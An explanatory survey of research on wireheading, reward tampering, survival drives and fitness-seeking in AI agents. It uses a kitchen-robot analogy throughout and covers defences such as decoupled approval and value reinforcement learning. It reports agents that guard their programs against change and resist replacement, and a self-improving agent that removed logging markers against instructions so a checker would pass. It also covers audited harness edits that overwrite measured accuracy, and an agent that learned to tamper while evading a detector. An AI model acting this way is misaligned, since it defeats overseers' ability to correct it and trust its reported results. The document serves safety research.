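Suppose a company makes kitchen robots. A robot that hides its off switch because its goal is to keep running is seeking survival. If customers like how a robot cleans and the company copies its software into next year's model, the company has selected that robot, whatever the robot's goals are. A robot that has worked out how the company chooses, and cleans well so that the company will copy it, is seeking selection.

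All these robots may clean equally well for years, but they would behave differently if they had a chance to cheat. The robot with the survival goal would cheat to keep running, and the one that wants selection would cheat to improve its ratings. The merely popular robot wouldn't look for ways to cheat. But if it happened to have a fault that inflated its ratings, the company would copy the fault when it copied the robot.

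### An agent that wants to stay as it is

Ring and Orseau, who devised the delusion box, also describe a survival agent. Its utility at each step is

utility = 1 if its program is identical to the original, 0 otherwise

and it adds up this utility over a fixed number of future steps. The world can read and rewrite the program, so the agent has something to lose. Knowing what might damage its program helps it to avoid damage, so it normally has no use for false observations. The exception is a world that attacks any agent that leaves the box alone.

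A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduced the "Simpleton Gambit", a test of whether an agent would choose to modify itself to its own detriment. The survival agent would refuse, because any modification reduces its utility to 0. This also protects it from goal rewriting, because its goal is part of its program and it can't replace the goal and still match the original.

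Input tampering is harder to rule out. In the formal model, the agent always sees its true program because the delusion box filters only its other observations. A real robot would have to check its program, perhaps by comparing a digital fingerprint of it with a stored one. If the robot's utility function depends only on the result of that comparison, the robot can overwrite the result and receive maximum utility while its program decays.

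The survival agent may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau imagine a world in which one action is harmless and the other deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. For the kitchen robot, the harmful action might be opening the cellar door. If the robot plans 100 steps ahead and is nearly sure that the kitchen is safe, staying there is worth about 100 and opening the door is worth about 99. No plan can be worth more than 100, so nothing in the cellar could make up for the lost step.

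After enough bad experiences, the robot never opens the door again. If an electrician then repairs the fault, the robot won't find out. Avoiding the cellar may even make it less likely to survive, since the cellar could contain a leaking pipe that will eventually flood the kitchen.

### Why a reward-seeker may guard its program

An agent that seeks only reward does not value survival for its own sake. But Ring and Orseau argue that if it has a delusion box and the world can alter its program, its best policy may be the same as the survival agent's.

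They assume that the world can turn the agent into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The intact agent sets the box to show 1, so the reward is 1 whenever the program is intact and 0 whenever it isn't. The survival agent scores these two states the same way. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they rank all plans in the same order.

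The argument covers agents that already know how their world works, though Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving in much the same way. The argument depends more on its assumption about the simpleton. If the world could instead install a very stupid program that also sets the box to 1, the survival agent would resist. The reward-seeker would have no reason to, because it guards its program only to keep the box set to 1, and the reward would keep coming.

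The result also doesn't extend to every drive. A knowledge-seeking agent has to stay intact in order to learn, but it also needs something new to learn. An agent with a goal such as reaching a certain place might first find somewhere safe and then use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The scale of the rewards matters too. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied death in AIXI, the theoretical ideal of a reinforcement learner. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and Martin et al. interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If they add up to 0.98, for example, the agent estimates a 2 per cent chance of receiving no further percepts.

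Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best, but it does once an agent can die, because a dead agent gets a reward of 0. An agent that gets 0.6 a step does better alive than dead. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent gets −0.4 a step for the same work and does better dead. Martin and colleagues show that adding a constant to the rewards can turn a suicidal agent into a dogmatically self-preserving one.

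Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, and death is worth 0, which makes survival attractive. If the rewards ran from −1 to 0, the best reward the delusion box could show would be 0, the same as death, and the agent would have no reason to defend itself. A designer shouldn't rely on this, however, because an agent that is indifferent to its own destruction isn't much use.

### When is it still the same agent?

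A survival agent that insists on exactly the same program can't accept any improvement. If a virus is about to erase the kitchen robot and a one-line patch would save it, installing the patch already counts as death. A robot that is supposed to last needs a looser standard of "still me", and each of the obvious ones leaves room for ontological capture:

| What counts as "still me" | What it sensibly allows | How the robot could stretch it |
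|---|---|---|
| A program with the same goal | Faster image software | Counting any robot that cleans kitchens |
| A program 99 per cent the same as yesterday's | Small repairs | Replacing a different 1 per cent each day until nothing is left after 100 days |
| Any copy of the program | Restoring a backup after a fault | Counting a file that nobody will ever run |

An agent that seeks survival has a lot to gain from a lenient standard for what counts as survival. Eubanks (2008) calculates in *Survival Strategies* how long data can last on unreliable hard drives. A single drive with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year has about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If the owner instead adds one drive a year and rebuilds any that fail from the others, the data has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. This works only if the drives fail independently. Even a 1 per cent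 annual risk of losing them all at once would reduce the chance of lasting forever to zero.

The calculation depends on treating a copy as the same thing as the original. That makes sense for tax records but, as Eubanks points out, not for an oil painting. Suppose the kitchen robot at first counts only the program running in its own body as itself, while the manufacturer keeps backups in several cities. If the robot starts to count the backups too, its expected survival improves greatly, although nobody has made it any safer. This is ontological capture if the drive favoured the change and the earlier robot would have regarded a backup as a different robot. It is not capture if the robot counted backups from the start, because then it simply has an easier goal.

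Comparing each new version with the original, rather than with the previous one, would stop the gradual replacement. It wouldn't settle questions that the original standard doesn't cover, such as whether a robot with the same memories and a different goal has survived.

Eubanks describes another difficulty for an intelligent survivor. It may start with a rule against destroying itself, but it must be able to change its rules because it can't foresee every danger. People, for example, have strong survival instincts but still fall asleep while driving. Someone who could rewrite the part of her brain that makes her drowsy would be safer on the road, but she could also switch off hunger or pain for good. As with the limits on judging modifications, no general method can tell for every self-modifying program whether it will ever drop its rule against destroying itself.

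### Selection that needs no goal

Living things have lasted mostly by being numerous and varied, without needing survival as a goal. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) applies the conditions for natural selection to AI systems: the systems must vary, later versions must retain something of earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Developers meet these conditions when they run several models, build new ones from the old, and keep the ones that do best, even if none of the models has spreading as a goal.

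Selection can produce drives that aim at something other than what it selects for. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on human evolution, explains why people don't spend their lives pursuing reproduction. In one example, a child eats fatty food and survives the winter because of it. No brain before the human line could have worked out that connection, but genes could build brains that found fat and sugar rewarding, which produced the right behaviour without foresight.

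When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already enjoyed. They couldn't have planned for genetic fitness, because nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. The essay also lists discovering truths, forming alliances and scaring off competitors among the things evolution made rewarding, so curiosity and the drive for status are also proxies for reproduction.

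A proxy works only while it correlates with what it stands for. Sweetness was a good sign of useful calories when it came from fruit, but a much worse one once people could make sweets. Sex usually led to children until people had reliable contraception.

This isn't wireheading under the definition used here, because nobody meant sweetness to measure anything, and a couple who use contraception may be getting what they want. If evolution had been a designer, this would be ordinary reward hacking, because the tongue detects sugar correctly but sugar is no longer a good measure of what a body needs.

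A creature that pursued reproduction directly would avoid these mistakes, and the essay considers such a creature possible in principle. But the creature would have to decide what counts as reproducing. Suppose it starts by wanting grandchildren and then learns that evolution depends on copies of genes. A laboratory machine can make a billion copies of a stretch of DNA in about thirty doublings. If the creature's drive leads it to accept those copies in place of grandchildren, it has undergone ontological capture.

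### Learning to want selection

Training is also a selection process, and it might produce an AI that wants to be selected. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI's behaviour as the result of many patterns of computation that compete for influence. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions it rewards. A pattern is fit if its actions give it more influence over what the AI does once people are using it.

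A "fitness-seeker" pursues this influence, or something that closely causes it, for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, distinguishes several kinds and contrasts them with schemers:

| Kind of AI | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High reward in the current episode of training |
| Return-seeker | High discounted reward from the current action onwards |
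| Influence-seeker | To be the one doing the work after training, even if this costs it reward |
| Schemer | Some further result, such as long-term power, for which it needs influence |

The reward-seeker and the return-seeker behave alike when the only reward comes at the end, as it usually does for language models. A reward-seeker and an influence-seeker should behave differently in what Redwood Research calls an "honest test", in which the developers give the AI real control over its own training on an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believes the developers takes the reward, although this may lead them to replace the AI, while an influence-seeker turns it down to avoid being replaced. These are idealised cases, and Redwood Research expects real motives to be mixed.

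Turner's objection that reward needn't become an agent's goal still applies here. *The behavioral selection model* allows for AIs that do equally well in training through a patchwork of narrower motives. It also uses an example to show that selection favours wireheading only if the tampering changes the number that selection depends on. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If passing tests is the only way to raise that number, training strengthens this motive. If the AI can edit the log, it gets the number it wants, but training uses a separate figure and so doesn't strengthen the motive.

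Fitness-seekers may be especially exposed to ontological capture, although this is an inference. Redwood Research notes that concepts like "reward" and "influence" apply poorly in many situations, such as when the AI fully controls the reward process. An influence-seeker also has to decide what should have the influence. If its developers retire it but train a successor on its old answers, it could decide that this counts as being selected.

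In a later note, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the same author concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. This omission is serious here because an agent might redefine its concepts during such reflection. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. But this resemblance is weak evidence that the models are motivated to seek fitness, because selection can produce the same behaviour without that motive.

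### From proof to trial and error

Some programs now rewrite their own code, and their designers keep the versions that score well. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than keeping its current program. Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines* that keeping the current program includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't take the first small gain at the expense of a larger one. Its utility is the reward it expects over the rest of its life, and Schmidhuber notes that this takes account of actions that extend its life, so the machine can have a reason to survive without having survival as its goal.

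Proof is a demanding standard. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn that a machine's way of reasoning about its successors can be so powerful that it leads to contradictions, or too weak to approve obviously good changes. Later practical systems test their rewrites instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that produce altered versions of themselves. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the archive lets the system explore many lines of descent in parallel.

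The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer to the biological meaning of fitness, because it chooses which agents to develop by how well their whole families do:

family score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests they have taken

Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 90, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 56 of 90. A is the better agent, but its family score is 0.26 and B's is 0.60, so the search is more likely to build on B.

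In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve too. They freeze an evaluator for a period while it grades the other agents, then replace it only if a challenger does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. With an evolving code reviewer, their coding agent passed 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a version with fixed evaluation.

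This arrangement could lead to feedback tampering. In the coding run, 83 per cent of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer share, so an edit might make the reviewer more lenient as well as the coder more skilful. The fixed examples should reveal a general increase in leniency, but they could miss leniency towards code unlike the examples.

A simpler case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting program whose developers set it to reduce a fault in which agents pretended to have used a tool. The checker looked for markers that the agents' code logged whenever they actually used a tool. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one version removed the logging, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, and scored highly without fixing the fault. This is input tampering, because the checker worked as before but its input was missing the markers. Such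 cases were more common when the agents could see the scoring functions.

### How common is tampering?

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for similar changes in the published records of five systems. A harness is the code around a language model that runs its tools, manages its memory and often tests its work. In the paper's illustration of tampering, two lines hidden among harmless edits replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

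| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

ScientistOne is a borderline case, because its agents alter their task files and shared settings but don't evolve their own harness.

GPT 5.6 Luna, a language model, did the flagging. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues had another model plant tampered edits in real code changes, each with a harmless counterpart in the same place. Luna flagged 74.9 per cent of the tampered edits and 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

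A false-alarm rate of 6.3 per cent per edit can produce a much higher rate per iteration. If an honest iteration contained ten edits like the planted ones, and the errors were independent, Luna would flag about 48 per cent of such iterations. Luna probably flags ordinary edits wrongly less often, since the planted ones were designed to resemble tampering. It also misses about a quarter of actual tampering. The percentages are therefore rough, and they may exaggerate the differences between systems that change a lot of code at once and systems that change a little. But false alarms alone could explain the ADAS figure only if its iterations typically contained nearly thirty edits like the planted ones.

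The label "tampering" also covers more than wireheading, such as using data without permission, leaving out required tests and crediting a result to the wrong source, which made up 48 per cent of the findings in AFlow. In HyperAgents, by contrast, 59 per cent of the findings were in code that evaluates the agents. Luna judged only what an edit did to the code, so the audit doesn't show that any system intended to cheat or that every flagged edit raised a score.

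The final best agents in HyperAgents carried an average of 5.2 flagged changes, and those in the Darwin Gödel Machine carried 3.5. Some of these changes had entered in the first ten iterations and lasted for dozens more. A change could have persisted because it inflated the score and selection favoured it, or because it made no difference to the score but sat in the same program as a real improvement. The audit can't separate these explanations, and neither requires an agent that wants to survive.

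### A lineage that cheated less

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging trend. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research, and keeps a new version only if it beats the best so far. The agent sees one score while it works on a task, but the system selects versions by a separate grade on data the agent can't see. In eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

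The researchers then measured reward hacking on a kind of task that had played no part in the selection. Each agent had to speed up a small piece of code for graphics chips and saw only how fast the piece ran on its own. The researchers put the result into a complete training program to find out how much of the gain survived. They compared 38 combinations of code and training program:

| Agent | Share of cases with reward hacking |
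|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
| Best after 47 steps | 39% |
| Best after 85 steps | 32% |
| Built by human engineers | 39% |

The fall from 55 to 32 per cent is a change from about 21 cases to 12, in a single lineage. This shows that selection by score doesn't always make agents cheat more, but not that it usually makes them cheat less. It doesn't contradict the audit, because one study counts suspect changes to an agent's own code and the other counts misleading results on a task.

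Hiding the grade is a plausible explanation, because an agent that exploits the visible score gains nothing if the exploit fails on the hidden data. The Darwin Gödel Machine cheated more when it could see its scoring functions, which supports this explanation. But Srikanth and colleagues didn't identify which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts reminding the model that a hidden test will score its work and that it should prefer robust solutions. Another addition, a rule against choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, can't have contributed much, because it never changed a choice in any run where the researchers checked it.

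The final agent also altered part of its own evaluation. On one task, the hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added a patch that let the other cases count. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as repairing the evaluation instead of exploiting it. That seems right, since the patch fixed a faulty measurement, as cleaning a greasy camera lens does. But it also shows that the agent's code could affect a grade that was supposed to be out of its reach. A different patch in the same place might have counted the failed case as a pass.

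## Designs that change what is evaluated

Hiding the score from an agent protects it only while the agent can't access it. Some designers assume that a capable agent will eventually gain access, so they change what the score measures to keep tampering from raising it.

### Scoring the inferred world

Hibbard noticed that he judges his dogs' happiness without looking at them. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. *Model-based Utility Functions* describes an agent that works in much the same way:

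1. The agent infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed.
2. It uses the model to estimate the state of the world, including the parts it can't see.
3. Its utility function scores the estimated state instead of the observation.

When the agent is unsure of the state, it takes an average:

utility = Σ (probability of a state, given the history) × (score of that state)

If a clean kitchen scores 1 and a dirty one 0, a kitchen robot that is 90 per cent sure the kitchen is clean has a utility of 0.9. The history includes the robot's own actions, so the robot knows when it has put a photograph in front of its camera, and the photograph doesn't make it any surer that the kitchen is clean.

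The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's parts directly and instead write a description for the agent to match later. In one of Hibbard's examples, the function gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The description of Smith might include his address and some photographs. After a training period, the agent looks for something in its model that fits the description. If it finds nothing, it fails or keeps learning. The designers therefore need to know roughly what the agent will find.

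To show why such an agent would decline the delusion box, Hibbard invented a world that amounts to three switches, each on or off. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it guesses the third correctly. It can also replace what it sees with any values it likes. The third switch always copies the first switch's position from one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching is right every time. The first switch follows a rule based on the other two, but at each step it has a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite.

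An agent that looks at made-up values has to work out the positions from the rule, and its errors accumulate. After 70 steps its guess would be right only about 72 per cent of the time. The agent earns nothing from the made-up values themselves, so it leaves the real ones alone. But if the first switch always followed its rule, an agent that had learned the rule would no longer need to see the real values and would have no reason to keep the box switched off.

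Hibbard offers examples, not a general proof, and the instruction to "score the world" is too loose because, as Everitt and Hutter point out, the agent's sensor is part of the world too. A utility function that scores what the sensor will report is therefore a function of the state of the world, and an agent with this function will jam the sensor at the maximum. They prove that the agent has no reason to do this if its utility function ignores the sensor's setting. The designer must then be able to tell which parts of the agent's model represent the sensor.

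*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that when reward depends on a state the agent can't perceive, the learning problem is in general unsolvable, even if every mistake can be reversed. Suppose the robot's true score depends on mould inside a wall that none of its sensors can reach. The robot's history is the same whether the wall is mouldy or dry, so it can't learn from experience which is the case. Designers using Hibbard's approach can tell the agent that mould is bad, but they can't make the mould visible to it.

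### Treating reward as evidence

A utility function over states is hard to write by hand when the goal is something like making people happy, or when the agent's model is a neural network that its designers can't read. Everitt and Hutter therefore keep the reward signal but use it as evidence about the true utility function. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a probability that each is the true one, then updates those probabilities as it receives rewards.

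This change isn't enough on its own. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent which maximises its expected score under the utility function it will come to believe in behaves exactly like a reward-maximiser. In their chess example, the agent considers two functions:

| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

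Suppose the agent deliberately loses and jams its sensor to report 1. Only the second function assigns 1 to a lost position, so the agent becomes certain that losing was the goal all along and values this plan at 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under either function. The agent has manipulated its evidence to support an easier goal.

The remedy is a constraint on actions. For every state that an action might lead to, and for every possible reward r, the agent compares two of its own predictions:

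probability that the sensor reports r = probability that the true utility function gives r

The agent may take the action only if the two sides are always equal. If it plans to lose the game with a jammed sensor, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/3 when r = 1, so it must reject the plan. It is still allowed to lose with the sensor intact, but that is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

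The main theorem states that, under this constraint, the value of an action reduces to

value = Σ (probability of a state) × (present belief in a utility function) × (that function's score for the state)

The formula no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The proof relies on permitted actions leaving the agent's average future belief equal to its present one. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't tell you whether there is any milk, but seeing it should. If you had decided to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes, you would know before opening the door that you would see milk.

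The constraint's main advantage is that nobody has to list the forbidden actions or recognise a jammed sensor inside the agent's model. But it doesn't forbid all tampering. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, because both functions give 0 there. Everitt and Hutter show only that the agent has no motive to jam its sensor, and they assume that sensors rarely jam by accident.

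They also assume that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is intact. To make them agree, they suggest finding a few situations in which the sensor certainly works and calculating the probabilities of the utility functions from the rewards the agent expects there.

They tested this in a small simulation with five situations, ten possible utility functions and four sensor settings: intact, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward of −3, and stuck at the highest of 3. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent needed only two situations with an intact sensor to work out the probabilities of all ten functions, and under most parameter settings the constraint permitted only actions that left the sensor intact. The simulation shows that an agent can do the calculation, but the test is very easy because the agent takes a single action whose result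 it knows in advance. The theorem also covers only one action and one reward.

### Tracing the incentive

In the 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find where an incentive comes from. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For a robot with an editable scoring program, the arrows that matter are these:

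action → kitchen → reward

action → scoring program → reward

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. The scoring program is on such a path, so the robot may have a reason to edit it. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. If the program already gave full marks to everything, the robot would gain nothing by editing it.

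When something affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that uses a camera only for steering might clean it but would have no reason to cover it.

The designer can remove the path through the scoring program by having the robot score every future state with its current program, as the ignorant and realistic agents do. Later versions of the program then affect the score only by changing what the robot does to the kitchen, which is why a realistic agent still guards its program.

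A robot that judges outcomes by its present program can still hold up a photograph, which would fool that program as easily as a later one. The paper considers two remedies. A scoring program could read the whole history, including the robot's actions, and refuse credit for anything that follows a photograph. Such a program exists for any task that some fixed plan reliably completes, because it could reward only that plan. But anyone able to write it could program the plan directly. The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is for the program to score the robot's beliefs about the kitchen. The paper concludes that an agent which combines this with judging by the present program has no incentive for either kind of wireheading, provided that the program and the agent's model affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the program reads the agent's beliefs correctly.

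### Rewards that the agent can't influence

An agent that evaluates outcomes with its current reward program doesn't plan for corrections to it. If the robot's owner will announce tomorrow whether she wants the kitchen tidy or dinner cooked, the robot acts today as though its current program were final. A designer who wants the robot to prepare for either answer has to let it learn its reward function, and this brings back feedback tampering.

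One solution is to have the agent try to satisfy the user's intention, which it cannot observe directly, and treat the user's feedback only as evidence about that intention. In the diagram, every path from the feedback to the reward then runs through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the paper's world of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect and ignores sources it knows to be unreliable.

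This places a heavy burden on the designers, who must tell the agent in advance how feedback depends on intention. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the intention. If the designers specify the relationship incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Wanting information can also make an agent dangerous, and the paper mentions one that forcefully interrogates its user.

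In another solution, the designers choose a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting. The agent works out what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed that policy, then pursues that counterfactual function in the real world. If a robot persuaded its owner that she prefers a dirty kitchen, its goal would stay the same, because the goal depends on what she would have told it if it had waited quietly by the door. However, the robot may also ignore her real corrections if she notices a problem that would never have come up had it just waited.

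In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) later proposed a similar design for agents that learn their values from people. Its utility function evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If it uses the perspective of people today, an AI gains nothing by giving everyone a drug that makes them approve of whatever it does, because people today wouldn't approve of that future. But they might also disapprove of some changes that their grandchildren would rightly welcome.

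An agent can have an incentive to rig its learning process even when the learning is unbiased. The essay *rigged reward learning* describes a domestic robot that expects a person to arrive in an hour and choose tidying or cooking with equal probability. If the robot sets its own switch to "cook", it biases the choice. If it instead sets the switch at random, with equal odds, it favours neither task on average and can start work an hour early. With nine hours available and a reward of 1 for each hour of work, it gets 9 instead of 8. But there is a 50% chance that it does the job the person didn't want.

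In value reinforcement learning, a sensor that produced random readings with the right odds would satisfy Everitt and Hutter's constraint, which compares only probabilities. An agent that takes a single action has nothing to gain from such a sensor, but one that acts over many steps might gain by settling its goal early, as the domestic robot does. This is an inference, but it suggests that repeating the constraint at each step won't be enough to extend their theorem to longer tasks.

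### Asking about a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried to remove the incentive to tamper from the learning process itself by training agents on a supervisor's approval of individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

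Suppose the kitchen robot is equally likely to wipe a counter or to press a button that adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The supervisor gives wiping 1 and pressing the button 0. The average scores that reach the robot are:

| What the supervisor judges | Score for wiping | Score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The action the robot takes | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the robot presses the button half the time, whichever action it asks about, so both scores rise by an average of 5. Wiping stays ahead by 1, as the supervisor intended. Training therefore neither strengthens nor penalizes the habit of pressing the button.

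The calculation works only if tampering adds the same amount to every answer. If the button fixed every score at 10, answers given after a press would carry no information. If the robot could persuade the supervisor that pressing buttons is admirable, the separate question would offer no protection. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate their assumption.

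They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Each agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks on the floor, and it can push or throw the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the reading is ever wrong by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
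| Learns from approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Learns from approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learns from a reward it can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent has nothing to gain from the blocks, so 6 per cent is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The separate question brought tampering down to that level. But most of the fall, from 78 to 18 per cent, came earlier, when the researchers switched to approval and had the agent consider one action at a time. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't go out of its way to reach the blocks, though it will throw one it happens to pass.

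The detector's results show the risk of trying to catch tampering instead of removing the incentive for it. The detector almost always caught an ordinary agent that had not been used in its training. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

These tests used an unrealistically good supervisor, a neural network that was trained with access to the true rewards and so could rate any action by its long-term consequences. For the method to work equally well with a human supervisor, that person would have to do the same, but people often can't tell what a single action will lead to.

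### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem runs deeper than any particular sensor or program. When people send an agent a large reward, they mean that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent has to work out what that something is, and it may conclude that it is the sending of the reward. Broken into steps, the argument runs:

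1. The agent learns what its goal is from observations, such as the rewards it receives.
2. One of the goals it considers is that the reward should be sent.
3. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent has ever received fits it.
4. The agent plans ahead, and acts on the goals that it considers likely.
5. It is able to intervene in how the reward reaches it.
6. It will therefore intervene, and the reward will no longer depend on what people meant.

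The third step is stronger than it looks. Suppose the kitchen robot assigns a probability of 90 per cent to "the reward is for a clean kitchen" and 10 per cent to "the reward is for the reward being sent". It holds a photograph in front of its camera for a minute while the kitchen is filthy, and full reward arrives. If the robot assumes that rewards are accurate, this result was very unlikely under the first hypothesis, say 1 in 100, and certain under the second. The probability of the second hypothesis rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 per cent. Even if the robot ran the test only out of curiosity about its goal, it now has good grounds, given its beliefs, for faking its reward.

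Each design blocks the argument at a different point. Hibbard's agent doesn't learn its goal from reward, because its designers describe the goal. Neither does an agent that judges by its present program, although that program may still be vulnerable to false inputs. Value reinforcement learning treats reward as evidence but forbids experiments like the one with the photograph. It must also give little or no prior probability to the goal of having reward sent, because, as Everitt and Hutter agree, such a goal fits any reward the agent observes.

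An agent that treats its owner's intention as a hidden fact does not assume that reward always means what it seems to. If the designers have described feedback correctly, a robot that gets full marks for a photograph learns about the photograph and nothing about the goal. The counterfactual agent can influence the messages it actually receives, but not those it would have received under the harmless policy. Decoupled approval does without planning, and it also prevents an action from affecting the average comparison used to evaluate that action in training.

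Cohen and colleagues discuss their own concerns about such ways of avoiding the problem: agents that ignore the distant future, imitate people, avoid risk or infer goals from human behaviour, and quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the better of its ordinary options instead of choosing the best.

The argument's weakest assumption may be that a trained agent treats reward as evidence about its goal. Turner's objection also casts doubt on this assumption. *Reward Function Design* notes that in a common type of reinforcement learner, a learned value function, not the reward function, evaluates the agent's plans. The argument is most convincing for agents deliberately built to infer a goal from reward and pursue it.

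### Does the weakness move into the concepts?

An agent that scores its world model has no reason to fake what it sees, but its score depends on which part of the model counts as the kitchen. The agent might exploit that instead.

In Hibbard's world of switches, the agent's final goal can't influence which model it learns, because the goal plays no part in the training period. The agent chooses the model that best combines brevity with a good explanation of the history. Utility plays no part in de Blanc's translation between models either. However, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard expects agents in the real world to go on learning after training, and accepts that the match between the description of the goal and the model may then change.

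Suppose the kitchen robot's designers described the kitchen with a set of photographs, which currently match ten surfaces in its model. Four of the ten are clean. The robot predicts that if it spends the week studying those four under a bright light, its revised model will match the photographs to them alone. What it does next depends on which model it uses to score next week:

- With the model it will have by then, a week of study is worth 1, so the robot has no need to wipe anything.
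- With the model it has now, a week of study is worth 0.4, and the robot does better by wiping.

This is the same difference as between the hedonistic and realistic agents, but it applies to concepts instead of goals. Hibbard doesn't analyse the case, so this is an inference from the design. Scoring with the present model amounts to keeping the old concepts for evaluation, and an ontological crisis makes it fail in the same way.

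A change of model can also reverse an agent's goal when the agent's drive plays no part in the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example, adapted here to the kitchen. The robot's belief is a pair of numbers, and its reward is the first number, the probability that the kitchen is clean. When the robot is confident that the kitchen is clean, its belief is (0.9, 0.1) and its reward is 0.9. After further training, the model happens to store the same belief in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). The reward is still the first number, so it falls to 0.1 even though the kitchen hasn't changed, and the robot can now raise it by making a mess.

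An agent that foresees that its reward function could misread a changed model has a reason to stop the model from changing, which may also stop it from learning. Alternatively, it can update the reward function to match the new model. An agent that ignores the effect has no reason to steer its model in either direction, which protects well against capture by planning, but someone else then has to notice when the reward function starts to misread the model. The paper warns that an agent could also exploit such misreadings by getting into belief states that cause them.

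Hibbard acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for factual errors, but capture can occur without any. The robot that counts only four surfaces as the kitchen can predict every stain on the other six, so it would never make a prediction error that led it to revise what it counts as the kitchen.

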